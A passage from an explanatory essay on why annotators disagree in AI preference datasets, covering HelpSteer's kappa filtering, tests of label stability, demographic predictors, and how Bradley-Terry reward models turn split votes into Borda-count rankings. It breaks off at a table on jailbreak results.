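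Schaekermann and colleagues found that discussion can make answers more accurate. Whether a group could resolve a case depended on how strongly its members disagreed at first, why they disagreed, and how much and how well they discussed it. The workers chose their reasons for disagreeing from a list that included overlooked details, missing context, vague definitions and personal taste. Discussion can help more when someone has overlooked a detail than when people's tastes differ.

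The option to call a case irresolvable matters because pressure to agree affects people's confidence as well as their answers. In earlier research that the paper describes, jurors who had to reach a unanimous verdict changed their minds more often and were more confident in the result. Annotators who leave a consensus meeting sure of their label may therefore be sure partly because they had to agree.

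In preference labelling, the same meeting could produce both kinds of agreement. Suppose one annotator notices that Answer A to the question about the dying father recommends a dangerous dose of morphine. The others can check the dose and have a good reason to switch to Answer B. If they instead switch because the most senior person in the meeting prefers to wait until the father asks, the final labels would be the same, but the annotators would have learned only what that person prefers.

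### How HelpSteer2 raised its kappa

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets combined review with heavy filtering. For the second, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the annotation company Scale AI supplied about 1,000 American annotators, who scored single answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. Three annotators scored each answer at first, and two more joined if the helpfulness scores were more than two points apart.

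Every annotation then went through at least two human reviews and automated checks. Scale AI removed annotations by people it considered "untrusted" or who consistently had low agreement with others. For each sample, the researchers kept the three remaining scores that agreed most. They dropped about 10% of the samples because even those three helpfulness scores were more than two points apart. Altogether, Scale AI and the researchers excluded about half of the annotations.

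Weighted kappa rose at each stage:

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotations | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After reviews, clearer guidelines and removals | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After the last filter | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

The biggest increase is the hardest to interpret, because several things changed during that stage and the figures don't show how much each contributed. The researchers clarified how the guidelines applied to awkward cases, such as an unclear prompt, which probably did improve the annotators' work. But they also kept only the closest scores, and Scale AI removed people who often disagreed. Both of these steps raise kappa without improving any individual score. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that annotators can differ because of subjectivity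 or individual preference as well as misunderstanding, and described the two-point limit as a balance between keeping data and reducing noise.

A companion dataset shows the effect of discarding votes on its own. The same annotators had also compared the two answers to each prompt directly, on the scale from −3 to +3 that HelpSteer3 later used. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, report the kappa of these comparisons before and after each filter:

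| Comparisons included | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| All votes | 0.489 |
| The three closest votes, without pairs where these were more than two points apart | 0.843 |
| The same, without pairs whose average rounded to zero | 0.878 |

The whole increase from the first row to the last came from choosing which votes and pairs to count. Nobody reread an answer or changed a vote. The first filter removed 10% of the pairs. Of the remaining pairs, 22% had an average that rounded to zero, and removing those left 7,118 pairs for training and validation.

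HelpSteer3 kept the same rule, and its overall kappa is 0.890, ranging from 0.857 for the multilingual pairs to 0.897 for code. Wang and colleagues explain that a large split among the three closest votes suggests either that the task was "overly subjective" or that annotators had missed something important. The filter therefore deletes both pairs that may be contested items and pairs with mistakes that a reviewer could correct.

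The public version of HelpSteer2 left out the samples with the most disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, restored them, along with all the individual scores, and found a weighted kappa of 0.389. This isn't directly comparable with 0.791, which measures agreement on the helpfulness of single answers, because Zhang and colleagues worked out each annotator's preference by subtracting one answer's score from the other's. The difference contains the errors in both scores, so we would expect a lower kappa even without the restored disagreements. The rise from 0.489 to 0.878 is a fairer measure of what filtering did, because both figures describe the same votes on the same scale.

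### Three votes out of five

A rule that keeps the three most similar votes out of five can create agreement from any set of votes. Suppose five annotators each toss a coin to choose between answers A and B, without reading either. At least three votes will always match. If the project keeps three matching votes and discards the other two, every pair in the dataset will appear unanimous. Kappa will rise from about 0 before filtering to 1 afterward.

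HelpSteer's annotators chose from six grades, so exact matches were less common, but the same problem arises. Because the scale has no option for a tie, at least three of any five votes must favour the same answer, and votes for the same answer are never more than two points apart. The filter for large splits therefore can't remove any pair with five valid votes. If five annotators picked their grades at random, keeping the three closest would produce a weighted kappa of about 0.89, which is what HelpSteer3 reports.

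HelpSteer's annotators clearly weren't choosing at random. The kappa of 0.489 before filtering rules that out for HelpSteer2-Preference. Many of its pairs also had only three votes, which makes the filter much stricter. About 72% of pairs with three random votes would fail it, but only 10% of the real pairs did. The kappa before filtering and the share of pairs removed are therefore informative about the annotators, but the kappa after filtering is not, because random votes would score almost as high.

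The rule can also keep pairs on which annotators strongly disagree and drop pairs on which they mostly agree. A 3–2 split like the earlier one over the dying father can enter the data as a clear preference, even if the two outvoted annotators thought the winning answer much worse. Three annotators who give −1, −1 and 1 barely disagree, but their average rounds to zero, so the pair never reaches the reward model. HelpSteer2 added a fourth and fifth annotator when the first three disagreed sharply about an answer, so the pairs with five votes probably include many of the most contested ones.

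### Did the reward models improve?

The best defence of this filtering is that reward models trained on the data did very well. RewardBench measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. Wang and colleagues trained the same model, Llama 3 70B, on four datasets. It scored 88.8% with HelpSteer2, 79.1% with Open Assistant (a dataset made by volunteers), 73.9% with the data from Anthropic's first assistant, and 66.1% with the original HelpSteer (only one annotator per answer). HelpSteer2 was also about a tenth of the size of Anthropic's dataset. A reward model trained with HelpSteer2-Preference reached 94.1%, the highest score of more than 140 models on the leaderboard in October 2024.

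The best reward models trained on HelpSteer3 scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two harder tests. Both scores were about 10 percentage points above the best earlier results. Wang and colleagues then used one of these reward models to train a language model, whose score on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 62.4 to 87.0.

Developers have good reason to prefer HelpSteer2 to noisier data. But the comparisons don't show how much of the improvement came from filtering, because HelpSteer2 also had answers from newer and stronger models, more annotators per answer and better guidelines.

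The benchmarks also mostly test pairs where one answer is right. JudgeBench pairs correct answers with incorrect ones, and RM-Bench makes its rejected answers by inserting errors into good ones. A reward model can learn to spot these errors without learning how people disagree about the case of the dying father.

One part of RewardBench comes closer to testing ordinary preferences. It consists of older test sets, mostly of human preferences, which Wang and colleagues reported separately from the main score. There, the four versions of Llama 3 70B were almost level:

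| Training data | Main RewardBench score | Older test sets |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8% | 66.5% |
| Open Assistant | 79.1% | 66.7% |
| Anthropic's first assistant | 73.9% | 68.8% |
| Original HelpSteer | 66.1% | 67.7% |

The older labels contain many mistakes, which limits how well any model can do. The model trained on Anthropic's data also had an advantage, because some of the test questions came from the same project as its training data. Even so, HelpSteer2's lead of 10 to 23 points on the main score disappeared when the models had to predict other groups' preferences.

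### Giving annotators more to go on

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, compared different ways of checking preference data. They started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 points across several benchmarks. The same annotators then checked three similar sets of preference pairs, with more help each time, and the researchers trained a reward model on each result:

| What the annotators had | Average score |
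|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also an AI-written description of the task and of what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a strict procedure for using them | 74.2 |

Before the annotators checked anything, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 from asking people to judge the pairs again could therefore be due to chance, but the gain of 3.2 almost certainly isn't. In a separate comparison, curation by language models alone added 0.1 points, while human curation added 2.3.

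The full procedure required annotators to look up factual claims with a search engine and have an AI model run any code. They could consult AI assistants but had to make the final judgement themselves. As with the retina specialists, the improvement seems to have come from better evidence, and a second opinion without new information helped little.

The AI-written descriptions have more influence over contested items. For each pair, a language model described how objective and how controversial the question was, and drafted a guideline for choosing between the answers. Annotators could correct the draft, but for the question about the dying father, they would have started from an AI model's view of whether candour or comfort should count for more, and a tired annotator might well leave it unchanged.

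Liu and colleagues then extended the method to 40 million pairs, far too many for people to check. They kept pairs whose existing labels agreed with their best reward model and had language models judge the rest again. A second filter used a reward model trained only on human-verified labels. It kept a pair if the label agreed with this model and with either the language models or the best reward model. About 26 million pairs remained.

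The researchers also tried reversing discarded labels, so that the rejected answer became the chosen one. Adding these pairs raised their best model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6. Most of the original labels in this collection came from machines, and many were probably wrong, so reversing them usually didn't overrule a person's judgement. But applying the same method to human annotators' labels could reverse sincere minority preferences, as negative weights can.

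### Checking annotators against themselves

A company can try to make annotators more careful instead of correcting their labels afterwards, but it first has to find out who is being careful. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses how well an expert can judge this by relabelling some of an annotator's pairs and counting how often the two agree.

In their model, an annotator treats a share η of the pairs carefully and tosses a coin for the rest. The probability that the annotator and the expert agree is

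½ + c × η / 2

Here c measures how closely the annotator's and the expert's preferences match when both are paying attention. For each pair it is 4 × (p − ½) × (q − ½), where p is the probability that the annotator prefers answer A and q is the probability that the expert does. The project uses the average across the pairs it checks.

The next table compares an annotator who is careful with every pair with one who is careful with only 80%. The last column gives the number of checks a company would need to tell them apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction:

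| Kind of pair | Agreement if always careful | Agreement if careful 80% of the time | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear: both prefer A with a probability of 95% | 90.5% | 82.4% | about 190 |
| Close: both prefer A with a probability of 60% | 52.0% | 51.6% | about 170,000 |

Real datasets contain a mixture of clear and close pairs. On three of the four datasets the researchers examined, even a perfect test would need 100 to 500 checks per annotator to reduce the errors to a reasonable level. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, an expert would have to repeat a large part of that work. The researchers point out that a company able to afford this could hire the experts to do the labelling instead, but would then need a way to check the experts.

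When an annotator and an expert hold opposite values, scoring the annotator by agreement with the expert rewards carelessness. Suppose the annotator prefers A 95% of the time and the expert prefers B 95% of the time. An annotator who is always careful would agree with the expert on only 9.5% of pairs. One who is careful 80% of the time and otherwise guesses would agree on 17.6%, and one who tosses a coin for every pair would agree on 50%.

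Liu and colleagues propose showing annotators some pairs twice and checking whether they give the same answer. In their model, even a careful annotator sometimes changes their answer. If this happens on 5% of repeated pairs, someone who is always careful will repeat 95% of their choices, and someone who is careful 80% of the time will repeat 86%. The company could tell them apart with about 110 repeated pairs and wouldn't need an expert. An annotator with unusual values can score as highly as anyone else, because the test compares each person only with themselves.

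The company can then link pay to the results, either with a fixed bonus for everyone who passes a certain score or with a little more pay for each consistent answer. In the researchers' economic model, both schemes bring the company closer to the result it would get if it could observe annotators' care directly, but paying per consistent answer does so faster as the number of repeated pairs grows. Going from 100 to 400 pairs cuts the remaining shortfall to roughly a quarter of its size with pay per consistent answer, and to a little under half with a bonus. A bonus mainly motivates people whose scores are near the pass mark, whereas paying per consistent answer rewards extra care at every level.

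These conclusions about pay come from a mathematical model rather than an experiment with paid annotators, and real annotators can do things the model leaves out. Someone who always chooses the longer answer would be consistent without reading either. Swapping the order the second time would catch someone who always chooses the first answer, but it wouldn't expose a preference for length. Others might remember their earlier choices. An annotator who finds two answers equally good may also choose differently the second time, which the test would count as carelessness.

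## Why do people disagree about which answer is better?

Filters and reviewers usually remove disagreements without anyone finding out what caused them. Zhang and colleagues examined the individual votes behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and read a sample of the pairs that annotators disagreed on.

### Ten causes of disagreement

In MultiPref, four annotators judged each pair of answers, either calling a tie or choosing the better answer and saying whether their preference was slight or significant. For HelpSteer2, the researchers inferred each annotator's preference from their separate scores for the two answers. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. Preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators significantly preferred opposite answers on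 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

Zhang and colleagues drew up a list of causes from 100 random diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each, and agreed moderately well about the causes, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. They reported these frequencies:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
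| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |

The columns add up to about 160% because disagreement over one pair can have several causes. With samples this small, any of the larger percentages could easily be wrong by ten points.

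Very little of this disagreement is about right and wrong. One pair in MultiPref had a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. In HelpSteer2, a user typed "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a kind of database). One answer described the server and the other imitated its command prompt, so annotators had to guess which the user wanted, as with Mercury. Annotators can also disagree about errors without being careless, because some mistakes are hard to spot and people who spot the same one can disagree about how much it matters.

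The refusal category comes closest to moral disagreement. In one example, a user asked about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one answer listed some while the other said there were none. But no category really fits the question about the dying father, where both answers try to help and neither refuses.

A preference for short answers can be as stable as a moral conviction, so a pair of answers can be a contested item even when it raises no ethical question. Less is at stake in these cases, because if the majority prefers long answers, everyone else has to read more than they wanted to or ask for a shorter version.

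Disagreements about values may also be rare because the answers seldom differ in values. A grieving user might welcome a reference to faith, but annotators can't record that preference, or disagree about it, if neither answer contains one. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected answers to everyday requests from 21 language models. On average, only 15% of the sets of four answers included one that leaned towards traditional values such as religion and family. When the researchers told the models to write four answers that "represent diverse values", the share rose to 60%.

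The people who coded the disagreements were also guessing at the annotators' reasons. If four annotators choose at random between a long answer and a short one, they will often split, and a coder would probably attribute the disagreement to length.

### Labels with no preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many preference labels may not record a stable preference. They draw on sixty years of research into surveys and decisions. In 1964, Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, were only weakly related on several issues. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and gave an answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. The pattern of answers changes greatly when a survey offers an "I don't know"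 option, which preference labelling often doesn't.

People can also construct a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind. They choose differently when they hear that an operation has a 90% survival rate than when they hear that it has a 10% death rate. Some prefer A to B in a direct choice but give B the higher score. An annotator who has just read about patients' rights might want the user to tell the dying father, but after reading about grief, the same annotator might want the user to wait. Neither choice would be careless, and both would reflect something the annotator cares about, but neither would reliably predict what the annotator would choose next month.

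Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that a developer can reasonably train on it. They object to treating this preference like a settled conviction, or like a choice that depends only on the wording or order of the answers.

They recommend four tests, which a project could apply to the dying father's case like this:

| Test | What the project does | What a changed answer suggests |
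|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Shows the same pair again some weeks later | The annotator may have no preference |
| Reframing | Changes "Should I tell him?" to "Would it be right to let him know?" | The annotator is reacting to the wording |
| Reordering | Swaps the positions of the two answers | The annotator favours a position, or isn't reading carefully |
| Related items | Asks about other cases of candour against comfort | The annotator has no settled view on candour |

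Annotators may disagree because they understand the criterion differently, and none of the tests would detect this. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. Their labels will look like a conflict of values, although the annotators might agree if the instructions defined "helpful".

### How unstable are the labels?

Few preference datasets include the same person judging the same exchange twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in PRISM. To build this dataset, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to language models and score the answers on a slider from 1 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them, or 20%, the scores differed by at least 15 points.

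That figure probably overstates the inconsistency. Only 65 of the 136 cases involved the same answer to the same request, and in the others the person may have liked one answer better. Even those 65 weren't perfect repeats, because PRISM's participants scored each answer next to others, and an answer can look worse beside a good one.

Ghafouri and colleagues then classified the 44 cases in which the model was also the same. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four misreadings and one a genuine but unsettled view. One participant had scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

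The researchers believe that these problems are common in judgements about values, but the 44 cases support this only weakly. All 25 non-attitudes concerned greetings, thanks or questions of fact. Only four of the 44 involved ethics or politics, and none of those was a non-attitude. The topic also affected the classification, because the researchers reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting.

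Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of reframing a request with data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 annotators scored 150 requests for harmfulness from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent. Annotators scored the two requests in a pair within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. Only 5% of annotators had a gap of more than 30 points on two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, compared with 24% on two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One annotator scored the reactor requests 100 and 0, a difference that is hard to defend even if people could reasonably disagree about whether the wordings are exactly equivalent.

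Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. Inconsistency meant how much an annotator's scores varied across different requests on the same theme, adjusted for that annotator's general habits. Someone who condemns every request could therefore count as more consistent than someone who distinguishes mild requests from serious ones. A project that filtered annotators this way might favour strict people over careful ones.

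Carelessness may explain some of these results, although Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks. They also found that demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the differences in consistency, so a project couldn't avoid the problem by recruiting different kinds of people and would have to test annotators for consistency.

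### Do background and belief predict people's choices?

Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) take nearly the opposite position in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*. They want datasets to preserve legitimate disagreement for its own sake, as an expression of the variety of human values, though they accept that in practice it is hard to distinguish from error. One way to look for legitimate disagreement is to check whether people's choices follow their backgrounds or beliefs, since pure noise would not.

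Zhang, Milli and colleagues ran the largest such survey, with 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and chose the best of four answers to each. For most requests, the answers differed along one of two dimensions that sociologists use to compare cultures: from traditional to secular values, or from an emphasis on security to one on self-expression. Two answers represented opposite ends of the dimension, one was balanced, and the last was a language model's ordinary reply.

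The researchers scored each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1, leaving out the ordinary replies, and averaged the scores for each person. People varied widely within every country, but the five countries looked much alike. The sociologists' dimensions had come from questions about God, abortion and national pride, on which countries do differ. On everyday requests, a developer would learn very little about someone's preferences from their country. The language models' English answers matched the values of only 41% of the people surveyed.

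Some of the variation within countries must be chance, because each person's score on a dimension rests on only about seven choices, and fewer without the ordinary replies. If everyone made six counted choices at random, the scores would still peak around "balanced", and 46% of people would score at most a third or at least two thirds. The reported scores also peak there. Nobody answered the same request twice, so a better check would be to split each person's choices in half. If people who choose traditional answers in one half also tend to choose them in the other, the differences are real.

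In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues let participants choose their topics and encouraged them to raise values and controversies. The ranking of the 21 models depended on who was scoring. Compared with the overall ranking, one model ranked four places lower among Americans, another seven places lower in Asia, and a third seven places higher in Africa. Random groups of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings, so some of these regional differences may be due to chance.

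In a PRISM sample chosen to resemble the US population, even the most popular model was the favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others. A model no better than the rest would win 25% of the time. Length can't have been the main reason for the disagreement, because PRISM asked the models to keep their answers to 50 words, and length, formatting and refusals together explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

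For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 Americans, aiming for a balance of ages and ethnic groups. They asked each person to judge the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot. They later removed 19 people for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. About 60% of the remaining judgements were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

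Ethnic groups differed in how much their members agreed with each other, but which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latino annotators agreed significantly more than other groups by one measure, and White annotators did by two others. The annotators' majority disagreed with the company's own safety experts on 34% of the conversations. In most of these cases (30% of all conversations), the expert had chosen "unsafe" and the majority "safe". If a project used the experts' labels as gold questions, it would mark the majority wrong about a third of the time. The experts also write the guidelines for annotators, so they may have been applying stricter rules rather than noticing dangers that others had missed. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet separate sincere disagreement from mistakes and badly designed questions.

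People may also share a concern but draw the line in different places. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 online posts. Three annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 48.7% of training posts. In the test set, 405 of the 950 disagreements (42.6%) were only about whether a post was hateful or offensive.

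When two annotators chose different labels for one of those 405 posts, they had often highlighted the same words. In 58% of such pairs, more than half of the words highlighted by either annotator were highlighted by both. They had evidently noticed the same things, which makes it less likely that one had simply misread the post. But the dataset has no information about the annotators' backgrounds, so it can't show that the line between offensive and hateful depends on culture or belief. The minority "values" in the paper's title are therefore a guess. Muhumuza and colleagues concede that three votes per post are too few to distinguish different thresholds from noise.

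### The weakness of demographic predictions

PluriHarms tests this more directly, because Li and colleagues collected 10 demographic facts and 21 psychological measures for each annotator. People who had experienced more abuse online tended to give higher harm scores, while men, liberals and people with more education tended to give lower ones. But together, these traits explained only 2.3% of the variance in scores, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits, while features of the requests explained 27.3%. Even with the combinations, knowing an annotator's traits would reduce the typical error in predicting a score by less than 4%.

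Li and colleagues reply that annotators' traits could explain little of the variation in scores because most of it came from the requests, which ranged from harmless to appalling. That is a fair defence of the study, but it doesn't support a developer who hopes to use people's age and politics to work out what each of them wants.

Disagreement can reflect stable preferences rather than noise even when demographics predict it poorly. Suppose 60% of religious annotators and 40% of non-religious ones would tell the dying father, and nobody changes their mind. A pollster would call that 20-point gap large. Yet if the two groups are the same size, religion explains only 4% of the variance in people's choices, and someone who guesses an annotator's choice from their religion will be wrong 40% of the time, because most of the variation is within each group.

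Researchers can therefore recruit a perfect demographic cross-section of annotators and still know little about what any one of them prefers. An annotator's own earlier choices should predict their preferences better than demographics do, provided those choices were stable.

### What a 2–1 vote shows

Most projects collect too few votes on each pair to tell whether it is contested. Suppose three annotators judge a pair with a right answer, and each has a 90% chance of choosing it. The probability that they split 2–1 is

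3 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.27

Now suppose the pair is contested, and 60% of the population prefers one answer while 40% prefers the other. The probability of a 2–1 split among three random people is

3 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.72

Split votes are more likely on contested pairs, but they are common on both kinds. If 200 of a project's 1,000 pairs are contested in this way, the project should expect about 144 splits on those pairs and 216 on the other 800, so only 40% of its split votes would be on contested pairs. About 56 of the contested pairs would get a unanimous vote, which would hide the disagreement about them.

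The high rate of disagreement in HateXplain is weak evidence by itself that annotators had different values. With two labels to choose from, three annotators who were each right 80% of the time would split on 48% of posts, even if they all shared the same values.

More annotators make the two situations easier to tell apart. In the table, a vote counts as divided if the smaller side has at least the number of people in the second column:

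| Annotators | Smallest minority that counts | Chance of a divided vote if everyone is 90% accurate | Chance if the population divides 60–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 27% | 72% |
| 5 | 2 | 8% | 58% |
| 10 | 3 | 7% | 82% |
| 25 | 6 | 3% | 97% |

With ten annotators, about three quarters of the divided votes in the example would be on contested pairs. The Community Alignment dataset, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues published with their survey, allows this kind of analysis. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators, and at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts.

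### Asking the same people again

Adding annotators solves only part of the problem. Suppose 60% of annotators say that the user should be candid with the dying father. Six in ten may always put candour first while the rest never do, or every annotator may be torn and choose candour six times out of ten. One round of voting would look the same in both cases, even with a thousand annotators.

Asking the same people to choose again would show whether a 60–40 split comes from firm disagreement or from each person being torn. If people are firmly divided, they will all repeat their choices. If each person has a 60% chance of choosing one answer and a 40% chance of choosing the other, the chance that they choose the same answer twice is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so almost half of them will switch.

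Most cases will fall somewhere in between. The share of disagreement that comes from stable differences between people is

1 − (how often one person switches) / (how often two people disagree)

When the vote is 60–40, two random annotators disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. If 12% of annotators switch in the second round, 0.12/0.48, or a quarter, of the disagreement comes from people's own inconsistency, and the other three quarters comes from stable differences between them. Ghafouri and colleagues propose a similar division of the variance in labels.

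The formula works only if people judge the pair afresh the second time, so the project should wait a few weeks, mix the repeats with other work and swap the order of the answers. Someone who changes their choice may be undecided rather than careless, as with the repeated pairs that Liu and colleagues suggested. The project could tell the difference by also repeating easy questions, such as the one about Australia's capital.

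An annotator can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. Someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will keep choosing it unless evidence, such as an atlas, changes their mind. Asking annotators for reasons can help, because an explanation may show that one person relied on a false belief, or that two people understood "helpful" differently. In Community Alignment, annotators explained 44% of their choices.

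A project would need to repeat only a small sample of pairs. If it plans to collect three labels for each of 10,000 pairs, it could have 25 annotators each judge 30 of the pairs twice, which would take 1,500 labels, or 5% of the original budget. This would give it a rough estimate of how much of the disagreement in its data would remain if annotators judged the pairs again, though it still wouldn't know which of the other pairs were contested.

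## What does a reward model learn from split votes?

A project can turn split votes into training data by recording the majority's choice as a single label, which is the usual practice, or by giving the reward model every vote. The two datasets lead to different scores and sometimes a different ranking.

### One label or ten votes

Suppose ten annotators compare the two answers about the dying father, and six prefer answer A, which urges the user to tell him. If the developer trains on all ten votes, the average penalty is

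−0.6 × log(p) − 0.4 × log(1 − p)

where p is the reward model's probability that A wins. The penalty is lowest when p is 0.6, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives that probability when the gap between the scores is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. A wider gap would cost more on the four votes for B than it saved on the six votes for A.

If the developer first reduces the ten votes to "A is better", the penalty is just −log(p). It is 0.31 for a gap of 1, 0.05 for a gap of 3 and 0.007 for a gap of 5, so a wider gap always lowers the penalty. Something else has to stop the gap from growing, such as the end of training or regularisation (an extra penalty on large scores).

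Suppose the extra penalty is 0.005 times the sum of the squared scores. With the majority label, the gap settles at about 3.9, so the model predicts a 98% chance of A winning. With a penalty a tenth as large, the gap would be 5.8. With all ten votes, the original penalty reduces the gap only from 0.405 to 0.397. The gap therefore depends mainly on the annotators if the developer keeps all the votes, and on a training setting if the developer keeps only the majority label.

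In practice, a reward model learns from many similar pairs, each with a few votes. Suppose a dataset has thousands of pairs like this one, and the population divides 60–40 on all of them. The smaller camp will win the vote on some of them, but the majority labels will still exaggerate the support for A:

| Annotators per pair | Majority labels for A | Gap the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.41 |
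| 3 | 65% | 0.61 |
| 5 | 68% | 0.77 |
| 9 | 73% | 1.01 |
| 25 | 85% | 1.70 |

On contested pairs, paying for more votes but keeping only the majority label moves the reward model further from the real division of opinion. Using one annotator per pair is the cheapest design, and its labels match that division on average.

### When the winner changes

With three or more answers, the choice between majority labels and individual votes can also change which answer scores highest. Suppose answer A tells the user to inform the father, B advises waiting until he asks, and C recommends putting him off even if he does ask. Of the annotators, 55% rank them A, B, C, because they value candour. The other 45% rank them B, C, A, because they want to protect his peace of mind. The table shows how often each answer wins:

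| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

Majority labels rank A first because it beats both B and C. If the developer trains on all the votes and every pair appears equally often, B gets the highest score, about 0.53 above A's, and A's score is about 0.99 above C's. The model therefore predicts that B would beat A 63% of the time, although only 45% of annotators prefer B to A.

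This happens because each answer has only one score. The penalty is lowest when each answer's predicted wins, added up over all its opponents, match its actual wins. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the scores rank the answers by average win rate. This is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count.

Both rankings are defensible. Most annotators prefer A to B, but 45% rank A last and nobody ranks B last. Oddly, the result depends on C, which nobody ranks first. Without C, A would have the higher score. A would also come first if the project compared A with B more than four and a half times as often as it compared either one with C. A developer can therefore change the winner by choosing which answers to generate and which to compare, even if no annotator's opinion changes.

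InstructGPT's rankings covered every pair of answers to a prompt, so they came close to comparing all pairs equally often. Many newer datasets have only two answers per prompt. In that case, if the reward model could fit each prompt separately, both kinds of training data would favour the majority's answer. The resulting rankings could differ only because of what the model learned from similar prompts.

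### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this result covers much more than differences in values. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the criterion they applied, the day of the week or a momentary lapse. Whatever the hidden context is, a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks answers by their Borda count. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons, some penalty on large scores, and a model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

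The researchers also proved that if random errors affect every answer in the same way, the ranking normally matches the one we would get by averaging how much people value each answer. Careless mistakes by tired annotators may narrow the gaps between scores, but they don't change the order.

Differences in values can break this condition, because people may vary far more in what they think of one answer than of another. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose one point of benefit from reading about the grants and 20% gain ten. Including the information gives an average benefit of 1.2 points, but 80% of users prefer answers without it, so the reward model learns to favor those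 answers.

A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. The researchers proved that this prevents any method from always recovering the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They don't assume that average benefit is always the right goal, and they warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

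Another consequence is that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the example with three answers, the candour camp would get the result it wanted if enough of its members pretended to prefer C to B. B's average win rate would fall below A's 55% once more than 35 of every 100 annotators did this. They would need to know roughly how everyone else was voting, so this is probably a smaller danger in practice than annotators guessing what a reviewer wants.

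Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem in a simulation where each option was a number between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their own number to everyone. Options from 0.8 upwards were worth twice their number half the time and nothing the other half, so their average worth still equalled their number. But an option just below 0.8 won about 90% of its comparisons, while one just above it won about 45%. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count, so the options with the highest average worth ranked below many with lower averages.

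They also tested real preference labels from Anthropic's first assistant, half of which were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. The hidden context was the criterion that the annotators had applied. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both, and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer:

| Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Correctly predicts the more helpful answer |
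|---|---|---|
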